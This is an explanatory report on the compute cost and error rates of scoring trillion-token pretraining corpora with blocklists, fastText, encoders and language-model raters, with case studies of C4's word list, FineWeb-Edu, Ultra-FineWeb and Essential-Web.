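# The cost and accuracy of classifying trillions of tokens for filtering or conditional pretraining

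## How a training corpus is scored, and how cost and error are counted

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text called the pretraining corpus. A token is the unit of text the model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word. Most of the corpus comes from web crawls, and all of it is divided into documents, usually one web page each. Corpora now run to tens of trillions of tokens. The open models listed in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, were trained on 1 to 36 trillion tokens each, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

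A corpus of trillions of tokens is too large for people to read, so a developer who wants to treat some documents differently from others needs a program that scores every document. The score might estimate how likely a document is to contain knowledge useful for making weapons. The developer then picks a threshold and flags every document that scores above it.

Developers usually remove a flagged document. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists filters based on web addresses, word lists and classifiers as the standard means of keeping toxic text out of pretraining. Developers can also keep the document and tag it, for instance with a control token, a special token that marks what kind of text follows. Scoring costs the same in both cases, but the effects of a mistake differ. The model learns nothing from a harmless page removed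 by mistake, while it still learns the contents of one tagged by mistake, though under the wrong label.

Many of the methods for scoring a corpus come from filtering web text for quality. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building better training sets, scored every document in a pool and set the threshold by percentile, keeping, for example, the top 10%. A developer filtering for harm can't set a percentage this way, because how much to remove depends on how much harmful text there is, which nobody knows beforehand.

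### Scorers, from cheapest to dearest

The scorer that needs the least compute is a string match. A program searches each document for entries from a blocklist, a list of words or phrases, and flags any document that contains at least as many of them as the developer requires. This runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and splits easily across thousands of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text related to weapons out of a training corpus, and they left CPU work out of their compute accounts because it was so small. String matching also flags harmless documents, because words like "pathogen" appear in hospital leaflets and thrillers too.

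Joulin, Grave and colleagues introduced fastText, the next step up, in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). It keeps a table, A, with a short row of numbers for every word and, optionally, every pair of adjacent words. To score a document, it averages the rows for the document's words, multiplies the average by a smaller table of weights, B, and applies a function, f, that converts the results into a probability for each category. The output is f(BAx), where x holds the document's word counts divided by its length. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) showed that using two tables does not improve accuracy, because A and B can be combined into a single weight per word and category. A fastText scorer is therefore close to a blocklist with graded entries, in which some words raise the score slightly and others lower it. Word order beyond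 adjacent pairs does not affect the score.

fastText loses little accuracy on easy tasks. Joulin and colleagues used it to sort a large set of Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and it reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for a deep neural network. One pass of training took fastText 10 seconds on a CPU, while the 29-layer version of the network took seven hours on a GPU. Scoring is also fast. The fastText language identifier in *CCNet* (2019), a pipeline for extracting text from web crawls, handled 1,000 documents per second on one CPU core. At that rate, 15 billion documents take about 4,200 core-hours, or less than two days on a hundred cores. Researchers still use fastText because of this speed. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) ran ten fastText classifiers over every document in its sample, including one that reproduced a neural scorer with comparable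 accuracy.

The next kind of classifier is the encoder, a transformer like those used as language models, but built to read text rather than generate it. This type of neural network represents each token using the tokens both before and after it, and a small output layer turns the result into a score. It can therefore learn to tell a news report about an outbreak from a laboratory protocol that uses most of the same words. Encoders used for classification mostly have between 0.1 and 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The ModernBERT models that Warner, Chaffin and colleagues presented in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) have 149 and 395 million parameters and take passages of up to 8,192 tokens, while older encoders often stop at 512.

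The most expensive method is to prompt a large language model. The developer describes the category in plain language, pastes in the document and asks whether it belongs to the category. This needs no training examples, and the developer can change the definition in an afternoon. But the model has billions of parameters, and it has to process the instructions along with each document. If documents average 1,000 tokens and the instructions take 500, the cost rises by half unless the software stores and reuses the work done on the instructions. Developers therefore tend to have the large model label a sample and then train a small classifier on the labels, which is called distillation. O'Brien and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model label about 75,000 web documents, and used the labels to train and test an encoder.

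### What it costs to read a corpus

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the rule of thumb that the field still uses. When a network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a network of P parameters uses about 2P FLOPs. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many FLOPs. Training a model of N parameters therefore takes about 2N + 4N = 6N FLOPs per token. A trained classifier needs no backward pass, so it uses only about 2P FLOPs per token.

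Divide one by the other, with S for the tokens scored and D for the tokens trained on:

share of training compute = (2P × S) / (6N × D) = (P / 3N) × (S / D)

Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. For these, N includes only the active parameters. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. This is a realistic amount of compute. The rule gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, and *Apertus* (2025), on an open 70-billion-parameter model, reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ from an operation-by-operation count. The table shows how much compute various scorers would add. The GPU-hours are for Nvidia's H100 chip, assuming it runs at 40% of its peak speed.

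| Scorer reading the corpus | FLOPs for 15 trillion tokens | Share of training compute | Share if the pool is ten times larger | H100 GPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 0.15 billion parameters | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3,200 |
| Encoder, 0.4 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.13% | 1.3% | 8,400 |
| Language model, 32 billion | 9.6 × 10²³ | 11% | 107% | 670,000 |
| Language model, 70 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 23% | 233% | 1.5 million |
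| (The training run itself) | 9 × 10²⁴ | 100% | – | 6.3 million |

FastText is not in the table because the 2P rule does not apply to it. Its table of word pairs may have 10 million rows of ten numbers, or 100 million parameters, but each token uses only one or two rows, so the work per token is a few dozen operations rather than the 200 million that the rule would give.

The column for the larger pool matters because some developers score far more text than they train on. A developer who removes a small amount of harmful text scores about as many tokens as the model will train on, so S / D is near 1, but one who filters for quality may discard most of the pool. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) predicted that, for a training run of 10²³ FLOPs, keeping the top 10% of one web corpus and the top 30% of another would be best, which makes S / D 10 for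 the first and about 3 for the second. At these ratios, scoring with a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder would still take little compute compared with training, while scoring with a 32-billion-parameter model would take more compute than training.

The first factor, P / 3N, means that the same scorer adds a much larger share to the training compute of a small model. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models in *UberWeb*'s table, has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A 0.4-billion-parameter encoder reading those tokens once would add about 8% to its training compute, sixty times the share it adds to the 100-billion-parameter model. But a developer can reuse the scores for every later model trained on the same corpus, which spreads the scoring compute across those models.

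The rule is quite accurate for big models and rougher for small ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared it with a detailed count for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and found a gap of about 6%. The rule leaves out the comparisons that a transformer makes between each token and the others in the passage, and also the output layer that predicts words. According to the formulas in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the relative weight of the first omission shrinks with the cube root of model size, so at the same passage length it is about six times as large for a 0.4-billion-parameter network as for a 100-billion one. By Kaplan and colleagues' own formula, an encoder of standard shape with an internal width of 1,024 needs about 4% more than 2P on 512-token passages, but two thirds more on 8,192-token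 passages. ModernBERT avoids much of this by letting most of its layers compare only nearby tokens. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) notes that counting both omitted terms lowers its own overhead percentages by about a quarter for a model of 1 billion parameters.

Training can also take more compute than the rule gives. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 FLOPs per parameter per token in their runs instead of 6, mainly because their software repeated some forward passes to save memory. Even with all these corrections, the 0.13% figure remains small.

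GPUs are rented by the hour, and converting FLOPs to GPU-hours requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that peak actually achieved. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training between 20% and 60%. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation one GPU-hour delivers about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The table's last column uses this figure, and every entry in it would double at 20% utilisation.

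That column also assumes that the scorer uses the chip as efficiently as the training run does, which may not be true. GPUs lose time waiting for data from memory and for one step to finish before the next can start. Number formats also matter, since an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. Many encoders also pad short documents with blank tokens until all the documents in a batch are the same length, and then use computation on the padding.

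On a single consumer graphics card, Warner and colleagues measured ModernBERT-large, which has 395 million parameters, at 52,900 tokens per second on documents of varying length. DeBERTaV3-large, an older encoder with 434 million parameters, processed 12,300. The two differ by a tenth under the 2P rule, but their measured speeds differed by a factor of more than four. On documents of exactly 512 tokens, which need no padding, DeBERTaV3-large doubled its speed to 24,600 while ModernBERT-large's stayed the same, so padding accounted for about half of the gap. At the speeds measured on varying-length documents, scoring a corpus of 15 trillion tokens on that card would take about 79,000 hours with ModernBERT-large and 339,000 with DeBERTaV3-large.

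Real filtering runs show the same gap between FLOPs and GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues' entire filtering effort took 0.83% as many FLOPs as training, but the filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or about 18% of the GPU-hours used for training. An estimate based on FLOPs alone should be read as a lower bound on what filtering costs.

### What it means for a scorer to be wrong

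A scorer can flag a harmless document or pass a harmful one, and four measures of these errors recur in the literature. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the scorer flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

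All four depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues ran their encoder after a blocklist and tested it at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.0105. In the data for annealing, a short late stage of pretraining on selected material, the filter removed about 2% of documents at the higher threshold and about 5% at the lower one.

Suppose a corpus has 15 billion documents, averaging 1,000 tokens each, and the base rate of harmful documents is 0.1%. A scorer with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch 14.25 million of the 15 million harmful documents and miss 0.75 million. It would also flag 1% of the 14.985 billion harmless documents, or about 150 million. Of the 164 million documents flagged in total, fewer than one in eleven would be harmful.

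Now put the same scorer, with the same threshold, through a test set of 30,000 documents, one third of them harmful.

| | Whole corpus, 0.1% harmful | Test set, one third harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 15 million | 10,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 14.25 million | 9,500 |
| Harmful and missed | 0.75 million | 500 |
| Harmless but flagged | about 150 million | 200 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
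| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 9% | 98% |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The scorer is the same in both cases, and only the mix of harmful and harmless documents differs. Recall is computed only on harmful documents and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones, so the mix does not affect them. It does affect precision, because the ratio of true hits to false alarms equals 95 (recall divided by the false-positive rate) times the ratio of harmful to harmless documents, which is 1 to 2 in the test set and 1 to 999 in the corpus. F1 also depends on the mix because it is calculated from precision. Plain accuracy is uninformative too, since a program that flagged nothing would be right about 99.9% of the corpus.

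The raw scores are misleading in the same way. Suppose a classifier is trained on a set that is one third harmful, and documents in that set that score 0.5 have exactly a 50% chance of being harmful. A document from the corpus with the same score has about a 0.2% chance of being harmful.

Whether a precision of 9% is acceptable depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Removing them all loses about 150 billion harmless tokens, or 1% of the corpus. False alarms resemble the target, so the harmless text removed by a filter for biological weapons will be largely ordinary biology, whereas losing a random 1% of the corpus would hardly matter. The developer can instead pass the flagged documents to a better scorer. Running a 32-billion-parameter model on only those 164 million documents takes about 0.12% of training compute, against 11% for the whole corpus. This second pass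 can clear many of the false alarms, but it can't catch the 0.75 million documents that the first scorer missed.

Some real test sets are about one-third harmful, a mix that can make their results misleading. The one that O'Brien and colleagues built has 30,330 documents, 36% of them on the target topic. On the part made up of expert-selected documents and rewrites of them, their blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%; when they added web pages, precision fell to 44%. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of 53% before the addition and 69% after it. In the pretraining corpus, the same blocklist flagged only 8.4% of all documents, so its false-positive rate there cannot have been much above 8%. The rate was higher on the test set because many of the harmless examples were biology papers, and the added web pages were all ones that the blocklist had already flagged. Such hard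 cases are useful for training a second-stage classifier, but the false-positive rate measured on them is a poor guide to the rate in the corpus.

It still makes sense to load a test set with harmful documents, because at a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 30,000 documents would contain only about 30 harmful ones, too few to measure recall with any confidence. Measuring the false-positive rate, however, requires a large random sample of ordinary text. To reach even 50% precision in the example above, the scorer could wrongly flag only about one in 1,050 harmless documents. That would be about 19 false alarms in a test set with 20,000 harmless documents, but only about two in a set with 2,000.

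## Keyword lists alone: the C4 blocklist

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a well-studied dataset whose developers used a word list as their only filter for offensive text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Google team built it to train T5, a family of language models with up to 11 billion parameters. The team started with the text that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had collected in April 2019. They used simple rules to drop lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually meant computer code. They also dropped every page containing any word on a public list of obscene words.

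The list came from the image library Shutterstock, which used it to keep the words on it out of search suggestions and recommendations. In the notes to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock calls the contents subjective and says it judges each word by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That is a reasonable test for a search box, where a missing suggestion does little harm, but C4 used the list to delete every page that contained a match.

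### Why matching words costs almost nothing

A program can store the list in a hash table, where a lookup takes about the same time whether the list has four hundred entries or forty thousand. It then splits the page into words, looks up each one, and stops at the first match.

Looking up words should cost only a small part of what a full set of simple filters costs. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) timed three such sets on the same type of 32-processor machine, each with many rules for things like language and repetition. Their own needed 47 CPU-hours per terabyte, while those of DataComp-LM and FineWeb, another open web corpus, needed about 300. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, so running all the rules would take between 2,800 and 18,000 CPU-hours. At five cents per CPU-hour, that is $140 to $900.

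### What the list removed from C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) built C4 with and without the blocklist and left every other rule in place, so the difference between the two versions is what the list removed. They counted each word and punctuation mark as a token.

| | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 500 |
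| C4 with the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion | 430 |
| Removed by the blocklist | 30 million (8%) | 42 billion (21%) | 1,400 |

The list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because a rule that deletes a page for a single word is more likely to delete long pages. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, scattered at random, a 400-word page would have a 4% chance of removal, a 5,000-word page would have a 39% chance, and a 100,000-word book would almost certainly be removed. Real words are not scattered at random, but the removed pages were still, on average, more than three times as long as the ones that stayed.

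Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and automatically sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the sample, were largely sexual, so the list had a precision of only around 31% as a filter for sexual content. Other clusters covered medicine, law, religion, video games and infant care. Some were hate speech, which the list was also meant to catch, so the remaining 69% were not all mistakes.

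They next looked at pages that mention particular groups of people, using 22 search patterns for words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "women". For each they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and removal:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

A word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with removal is zero if pages with the word are removed as often as any others, and it rises as removal becomes more frequent. Words for sexual orientations scored highest, above those for race and ethnicity. PMI ranks the words, but it does not give the share of pages removed. Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages they read were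 therefore the kind of text the list was meant to remove, but the sample is so small that the percentages could easily be off by ten points.

The differences between dialects were much larger. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed by the blocklist | Share of the finished C4 |
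|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These shares imply that the list removed roughly 185,000 pages in African American English. That is less than 1% of everything it removed, but over two fifths of the crawl's small amount of text in that dialect. Part of the gap may come from the dialect model, which was trained on tweets and may identify African American English partly by words on the list, such as a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed. The removal rates also don't show how many of the removed pages were harmless.

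The blocklist also affected T5's tokenizer. Raffel and colleagues built its vocabulary from the cleaned text, so the tokenizer has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Innocent matches and missed harm

A word list flags harmless pages because it ignores context. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that the five C4 list entries with the most matches in a 2024 web crawl were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, and "sex" appears in medical studies that report results for men and women separately. The five most frequent matches for a second list it tested, meant for hate speech, included "married to" and "of white". Matching parts of words would add more false alarms, such as every page about the English town of Scunthorpe.

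The blocklist also misses harmful text that contains none of the listed words, such as an insult made by innuendo. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that 0.6% of C4's documents, or about 2.2 million of 365 million, still score 0.5 or more on Perspective API, a widely used classifier for rude and abusive comments. The figure for the training data of GPT-2, an earlier language model, was 4.3%, but the two corpora came from different parts of the web, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the blocklist.

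C4's rule removes any page that contains a word on the list, so it has no threshold to adjust. The developer can only edit the list, and each added word removes more harmful pages along with more harmless ones.

### From the filter's errors to the model's

A classifier takes context into account, but early experiments with toxicity classifiers showed the same unevenness and how it carries over to the trained model. Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, and others on versions of C4 further filtered to remove documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API. For 44% of harmless prompts, the model trained on ordinary C4 produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. Removing 15% of the documents lowered this share to 28%, and removing 78% lowered it to 17%.

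The strictest filter also raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to about that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. The loss rose more on text about actresses than on text about actors, and more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. When the classifier scored this model's output as toxic, it was often reacting to a group's name, and 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports a similar drop in quality on African American English in models detoxified after pretraining, and attributes it to biased training data for the classifiers.

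### Later audits

On recent web text, the C4 list still removes mentions of some groups of people more often than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied it to sentences from August 2024 that name people listed in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. The list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people with origins in formerly colonised countries, it removed 3% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. These figures come from removing single sentences, and C4's rule of deleting the whole page would have removed more.

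Part of this gap comes from the content the list targets. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common in the full sample. The hate-speech list removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. Its matches were mostly about race and misogyny, while the C4 list's were about sex, so a developer who uses only one list leaves most of the other kind of harm unfiltered.

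Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, retested the C4 list alongside three other filters. Of the sentences about transgender people that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 77%, compared with 49% for cisgender people. It flagged 61% for women and 47% for men. These rates are far higher than those in ordinary text because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged.

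Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters had flagged. This is weaker evidence of over-removal than it looks, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, and the figure covers all four filters, not just the C4 list.

The same audit also measured how much harmful text the filters missed. Three guardrail models, which screen chatbot prompts and responses, checked 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed. Each flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of them as unsafe. Two thirds of one model's flags were for privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was built to detect. Guardrail models also make mistakes, so these figures are not exact.

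### Word and address lists in current corpora

Dodge and colleagues recommended in 2021 that developers stop using blocklists on web text, and some have since dropped the C4 list. Gowtham and colleagues compared a set of filters that included the list with a later set that left it out and added several rules for deleting bad lines and documents. The later filters kept 16% more tokens after deduplication. Dropping the list must explain the increase, because every other change could only remove text. Small test models trained on the text kept by the later filters averaged 45.45, compared with 44.24 for the earlier filters, but the added rules may explain that improvement.

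*From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a small German-first model, describes a filter that uses the German and English versions of the list but removes a text only if the share of listed words exceeds a threshold that the developer can adjust. This keeps a long article with one swear word. The list is no longer maintained, according to the notes to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges many such lists into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages.

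Lists of web addresses have held up better. A common one is UT1, a set of themed lists that Fabrice Prigent of Toulouse 1 Capitole University maintains, mostly for school internet filters. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reported that its adult section had about 3.7 million entries and was updated two or three times a week. A developer can check the address before extracting any text from the page, which reduces later processing. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that combined a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a severity-weighted score for suspicious words in the address. Gowtham and colleagues use three word lists for addresses: some words count only when they stand alone, others count anywhere, and the mildest count only if two appear together.

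Address lists also make both kinds of error. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) added sites to UT1 if enough of their pages contained certain expressions. It chose recall over precision and acknowledges that its list includes many harmless sites. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), on a model that answers searches with web addresses, gives a rare measurement of the side effects. Screening with UT1 and a few other checks removed 2.6% of the addresses. In one set of searches for particular sites, it removed the page people wanted in 1.2% of searches, though some of those people were presumably looking for the adult sites that the screening was meant to remove.

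It is hard to know which extremist sites to list. *Beyond the pale* (2026) examined 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, and most of the openly extremist sites in the sample had contributed only one document. One document in such a sample can represent thousands in the full corpus, so blocking a known site may still be worthwhile. But a list can't cover sites nobody has found, and it doesn't help with hateful comments on ordinary message boards.

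### What keyword lists are still good for

Saving compute is no longer a strong reason to filter with a word list alone. Gowtham and colleagues classified 100 billion tokens with fastText in half an hour, while a 110-million-parameter encoder took 21.5 hours. A developer with the budget to train on trillions of tokens can also run a fastText classifier, which scores a page on all its words instead of removing it because of a single word.

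Lists work well when the target is a known set of sites or names. They can also select text for inclusion. *MixtureVitae* (2025) used address patterns such as ".gov" to collect government pages, then manually blocked spam sites with similar names. Anyone can read and rerun a public list, which is how Dodge and colleagues could determine exactly what the blocklist had removed from C4.

A list can also reach high recall on a narrow topic if its author accepts many false alarms. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a blocklist to find text about AI systems turning against people, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The list was designed to catch all 230 of the paper's labelled examples while flagging less than 10% of the training data. Its recall may be lower on documents outside that set. It also caught many technical documents on software, biology and military matters.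 Deleting a tenth of a corpus to remove one topic removes too much other text, but such a list can serve as a first pass before a better classifier.

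## Labelling whole web crawls: FineWeb-Edu, Ultra-FineWeb and Essential-Web

The best measurements of what it costs to run a trained scorer over trillions of tokens come from developers who filter for quality and topic, not for harm. Their scorers look for text to keep, so a miss discards a good page, as a false alarm does in a harm filter, and a false alarm keeps a poor page. Scoring the corpus costs the same for either purpose.

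### Copying a large model's ratings

FineWeb is a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they selected its educational pages. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate the educational value of 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5. They prompted the model to add up points for a list of criteria, which worked better than asking for a single rating. The prompt also focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that research abstracts would not get all the high scores.

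Rating the whole corpus this way would take about 1.5 million H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, so Penedo and colleagues trained a small model to predict Llama's ratings. They used an existing encoder, with its parameters unchanged, to turn each page into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then fitted a linear regression from the embeddings to the ratings, using 410,000 of the rated pages. They scored every page in the corpus with this regression, rounded the scores to whole numbers, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens.

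Scoring the 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about $12,000 at $2 per hour. Hugging Face's *fineweb-edu-classifier* has about 110 million parameters, judging by its 438-megabyte weights file at four bytes per parameter. By the 2P rule, scoring the tokens with it needs 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 2,300 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. The actual run took 2.6 times as long, so its utilisation was around 15%, or lower if the encoder truncated long pages. Scoring was still a small part of the project, since Penedo and colleagues spent an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours training more than 70 small models to compare ways of building the corpus.

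They report an F1 of 82% on held-out pages, measured against Llama's ratings. Hugging Face's model card for the scorer, *Text Classification*, breaks down the results for 46,867 pages, grouped below.

| | Llama rated it 3 or more | Llama rated it below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer kept it | 2,679 | 834 |
| Scorer discarded it | 1,660 | 41,694 |

The scorer's recall is therefore 62%, its precision 76% and its false-positive rate 2%. This recall and precision give an F1 of 0.68 for the pages to keep. The published F1 of 0.82 is consistent with averaging that score with the F1 for the pages to discard, which is 0.97 because most of the crawl is easy to rule out. The 0.68 is the appropriate figure for comparing this scorer with a harm classifier.

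The test pages seem to have roughly the same mix as the crawl, since about 9% of them are rated 3 or more and FineWeb-Edu is about 9% of FineWeb. The 76% precision should therefore hold for the corpus too. Most of the errors are also near the cutoff of 3. Of the 834 pages rated below 3 that the scorer kept, 764 were rated 2, and it kept 87% of the pages rated 4 or 5. Part of the disagreement must come from Llama, since a large model's rating of a borderline page is itself uncertain.

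Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The filter shifted the topics towards education and history and away from business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse on general web text, Reddit and tweets in African American English. Some of those losses resemble the ones toxicity filters caused in models trained on C4, although the FineWeb-Edu scorer was not designed to remove offensive text.

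### CPUs instead of GPUs

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, filtered the same corpus with fastText. They estimated that scoring 15 trillion tokens would take 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU, or 80,000 CPU-hours. They compared the 1,000 hours with the encoder's 6,000 GPU-hours, but the two figures are in different units. Eighty GPUs would finish the encoder run in 75 hours, much sooner than the 80 CPUs would finish theirs. At five cents per CPU-hour, the fastText run costs $4,000, about a third of the price of the GPU run, although the difference in arithmetic is much larger.

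The rate is also about nineteen times slower than that of the fastText language identifier in CCNet, if each CPU here is one core. Some of the extra time is probably spent preparing the text. Wang and colleagues strip accents, convert everything to lower case and run a language model's tokenizer over each page, and their classifier looks up sequences of two and three tokens as well as single tokens. When a scorer needs this little compute, preparing the text can take most of the time.

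Wang and colleagues put most of their effort into choosing the training examples. To test a candidate set, they took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on 10 billion more, with the candidate text making up 30% of the mix. If the model's benchmark scores improved, the text could serve as positive examples for the classifier. Each test took about 110 H100 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Scoring the whole corpus with the encoder would take as much GPU time as 55 of these tests. The final training set had 600,000 examples, half of them positive, including textbooks, instruction data and pages that a large model had rated highly. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small language models for personal devices, describes the same pipeline.

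Ultra-FineWeb evaluated its classifier by training models on the text it selected. After 100 billion tokens, a 1.2-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9 on nine English benchmarks with Ultra-FineWeb, 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 with unfiltered FineWeb. In a mixture with Chinese text and code, the lead over FineWeb-Edu shrank to about half a point in English and disappeared in Chinese. The comparison shows that fastText, essentially a weighted word list, can compete with an encoder at finding useful text if it has good training examples, but not that it is the better kind of classifier, because the two classifiers also learned from different examples. Retraining the classifier once on its own predictions improved the results, but another round made the English results slightly worse.

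### Twelve labels for every page

Both of those projects gave each page one score for one purpose, whereas the company Essential AI gave each page twelve labels that other developers could use for their own purposes. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting corpus of 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. Three of the labels place a page in a library-style subject index at increasing levels of detail, for example science, then mathematics, then algebra. Two give the type of page, and others cover the reasoning it contains, its technical correctness, the education a reader needs, and damage from converting the page to plain text. Most labels can have a second value for pages that fit two.

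Hojel and colleagues kept the cost of labelling down by doing it last. They started with 248 billion documents and first removed duplicates, pages in other languages and pages that failed simple quality rules. Labelling all 248 billion would have taken about ten times as long. One of the quality rules used the same kind of obscene-word list as C4, but it rejected a page only for more than ten matches and exempted pages that looked like mathematics or code.

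Essential-Web used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, as a teacher to label 104.6 million documents, then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on a sample of them. The student labelled the whole corpus in about 90,000 GPU-hours, which took about a week on 512 AMD MI300X chips.

The student labels 70 documents per second on one GPU, compared with 1.4 for the teacher. Hojel and colleagues also timed the steps in between, and the last column below extrapolates each speed to the full corpus.

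| Model | Instructions with each document | Output | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 23.6 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | Full | Long, 791 tokens | 1.4 | 4.7 million |
| 32 billion | None | Short, 51 tokens | 6.3 | 1.0 million |
| 0.5 billion | Full | Long | 5.1 | 1.3 million |
| 0.5 billion | Full | Short | 50.9 | 129,000 |
| 0.5 billion | None | Short | 70.3 | 93,000 |
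| 0.5 billion | None | Scores from a classification head | 189 | 35,000 |

Making the model 64 times smaller made it only 3.6 times faster. A language model processes all the tokens of a document together but generates its answer one token at a time. For each output token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and its stored computations on the document from memory, while much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. The teacher's answers averaged 791 tokens. Hojel and colleagues used a program to reduce each answer to a few lines of codes and trained the student to generate only those, which cut the output to 51 tokens and made the student ten times faster.

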